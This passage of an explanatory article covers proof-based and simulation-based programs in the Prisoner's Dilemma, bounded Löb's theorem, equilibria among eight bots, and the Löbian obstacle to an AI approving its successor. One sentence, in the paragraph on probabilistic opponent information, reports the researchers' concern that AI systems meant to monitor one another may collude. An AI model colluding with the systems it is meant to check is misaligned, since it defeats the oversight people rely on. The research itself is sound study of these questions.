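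The two programs therefore always take opposite actions. DupocBot cooperates only after proving that its opponent does too, so it must be the one that defects, while CupodBot cooperates. This is true for every budget. However, the proof depends on the symmetry of this system. If the axioms fixed cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, a proof and its mirror image might differ in length.

Duclaux and colleagues also corrected an example by Critch and colleagues. A program called DIMCID searches for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and defects if it finds one. When its budget is large, DIMCID defects whatever the opponent does. An "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so a proof that DIMCID defects would also prove the statement it is looking for, and DIMCID would defect. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, it follows that DIMCID defects. Critch and colleagues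 had thought that it would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator, since that opponent never defects. The correction also settles another of their open problems by showing that DupocBot and DIMCID must defect against each other.

### Proving that a search has failed

When DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Neither bot can prove what the other will do, because no such proof fits within the length limit.

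Duclaux and colleagues use a program called AntiBot to show that failures like this are sometimes unavoidable. AntiBot searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against a copy of itself. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. Finding a proof would make AntiBot cooperate, so the proof's conclusion would be false. If the proof system proves only true statements, the search must therefore fail and AntiBot must defect. "AntiBot defects against a copy of itself" is then true but has no proof of k symbols or fewer.

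A longer proof does exist, since one could go through every string of up to k symbols and confirm that none of them proves the statement. Proving that a search has failed can therefore take more symbols than the search allowed.

This affects DupocBot whenever its opponent cooperates by default. For example, CupodTrollBot defects if it can prove that its opponent's code is CupodBot's, and cooperates otherwise. Its search fails against DupocBot, so it cooperates. To cooperate too, DupocBot would have to prove within k symbols that a search limited to k symbols fails.

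Nobody knows whether such a short proof exists. If the system contained a short proof of a contradiction, it would contain short proofs of everything, and CupodTrollBot's search would succeed. So a proof that the search fails would also show that no proof of up to about k symbols ends in a contradiction. The system can prove this for any particular k, because there are finitely many cases to check. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the proof must have at least k^ε symbols, for some ε above zero. Duclaux and colleagues call the question of whether about k symbols are enough the bounded consistency problem, and they know of no answer to it.

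The outcome of DupocBot against CupodTrollBot depends on this problem. If a short enough proof exists, both programs cooperate, and if not, DupocBot defects. Duclaux and colleagues studied 78 pairings of twelve programs, and nine of the pairings are undecided for similar reasons. PrudentBot avoids the same difficulty by using a stronger system. A program with a limited budget could use a larger budget than its opponent, but this doesn't help two programs with the same budget that must each prove that the other's search fails.

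### Equilibria among eight programs

Duclaux and colleagues then let players choose among eight programs:

| Program | Rule |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always cooperate |
| DefectBot | Always defect |
| TitForTatBot | Cooperate if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot |
| DBot | Defect if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot |
| OBot | Cooperate if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
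| EBot | Cooperate if the opponent defects against DefectBot and cooperates with either CooperateBot or EBot |
| DupocBot | Cooperate if a short enough proof shows that the opponent cooperates |
| CupodBot | Defect if a short enough proof shows that the opponent defects |

TitForTatBot, DBot, OBot and EBot simulate the opponent to find out what it does. Duclaux and colleagues used the payoffs T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1, and assumed that no short proof exists in the undecided cases.

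Players may choose programs at random, and the equilibria form three separate groups. Both players always cooperate in the first group and always defect in the second. The third contains a single equilibrium, in which players mix CooperateBot, OBot and EBot and both cooperate with probability 11/18.

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player chooses DupocBot with a probability of at least 1/9. For example, a player may choose CooperateBot with probability 2/3 and DupocBot with probability 1/3. Against this mixture, DefectBot earns 3 points two thirds of the time and nothing otherwise, so its average of 2 is no better than the payoff from cooperation. If CooperateBot were any more likely, DefectBot would earn more than cooperation does.

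Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. All 1,000 populations, which started from random mixtures, ended in full cooperation. In 955 of them, CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DupocBot all survived. If short proofs do exist in the undecided cases, the number of populations that reach full cooperation falls from 1,000 to 959. Adding CupodTrollBot and a similar program that defects only against DupocBot also lowered the share that reached full cooperation, from 100% to 97.5%.

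Full access to an opponent's code is a strong assumption, so Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that were given only a probability for each possible opponent. A program cooperated if the opponents it would have cooperated with had a combined probability above a set minimum. When this minimum was 80% and the information reflected how similarly programs behave, no equilibrium was fully cooperative until the information removed 48% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity. From that point on, every simulated population reached full cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues consider such cooperation a risk when AI systems are supposed to monitor one another, because the systems may collude.

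### Simulation instead of proof

Programs can also avoid an infinite regress without searching for proofs. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates how the opponent plays against it and copies the opponent's move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another inside it, but the chain eventually reaches a program that cooperates outright. Every program in the chain copies this move, so both players cooperate. If ε is 0.05, each player's chain contains 19 simulations on average.

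The tradeoff is a slight vulnerability, because the program cooperates with a constant defector 5% of the time. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the defector averages 1.2 points, far less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. Defecting only occasionally doesn't help either. A program that defects with a small probability d gains about 2d points from its own defections but loses about 3(1 − ε)d, because its opponent's simulations sometimes end in defection. Two copies of Oesterheld's program are therefore in equilibrium as long as ε is at most 1/3.

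This method is much more practical than searching through proofs, and it also responds the same way to programs that behave identically. But Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer explain in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) that it fails with three or more players. With three players and ε = 0.05, each program simulates 1.9 others on average, so the number of simulations can grow without limit. Even with two players, the program cannot sustain every equilibrium in Tennenholtz's folk theorem. The paper proves that a generalized version can do so if all programs have access to the same random numbers, which they can use to stop simulating at the same depth. Without shared random numbers, no simulation-based program can sustain all of these equilibria.

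### Approving a successor

Löb's theorem helps two FairBots cooperate, but it makes it hard for an agent to justify replacing itself. *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* describes the problem as finding a way for an AI to replace itself with a better one that "believes in as much mathematics as the original AI".

Suppose the agent that runs the chemical plant discussed earlier takes an action only if it can prove the action is safe. It is considering a faster successor that has the same axioms and follows the same rule. The successor will have proved that each action it takes is safe. To conclude that those actions are safe, the agent must prove □φ → φ, where φ is "this action is safe", for every action the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, it can do this only for actions that it can already prove safe. It would therefore have to examine all the successor's decisions in advance,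 which defeats the purpose of having a faster successor.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 paper on self-modifying AI. An agent can avoid it for a while by choosing a successor with weaker axioms. If its own axioms include the assumption that everything PA proves is true, it can approve a successor that uses PA alone, but that successor cannot approve another one that uses PA. To allow for ten replacements, an agent would have to start with ten such assumptions, one on top of another, and lose one each time. Keeping its present code doesn't solve the problem either, because the agent would still have to rely on proofs it will find later.

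The same issue arises for the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. This agent runs an ordinary program for its task alongside a search for proofs. It may rewrite any part of its own code, including the proof search, once it has proved that making the change immediately gives higher expected utility than continuing to search.

Löb's theorem does not prevent every rewrite. The machine could replace a slow multiplication routine with a faster one after proving that both give the same results. Replacing the proof search is harder to justify, because much of the new search's value lies in later rewrites that the machine has not yet examined. To conclude that these will be improvements, the machine may have to assume that whatever its axioms prove is true. If it finds no suitable proof, it keeps running its original program, however bad that is. The post *Tiling Agents for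 Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which introduced Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, also calls Schmidhuber's criterion for switching "underspecified" as a guide for agents with limited resources.

Later researchers have tried to weaken the demand for proof or change the logic. *seeking collaborators*, a post about this research, mentions a limited positive result for agents based on logical induction, which can trust their own later beliefs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes logics that avoid the obstacle. FairBot's cooperation relies on Löb's theorem, so agents that use these logics might not cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The paper does not settle this.
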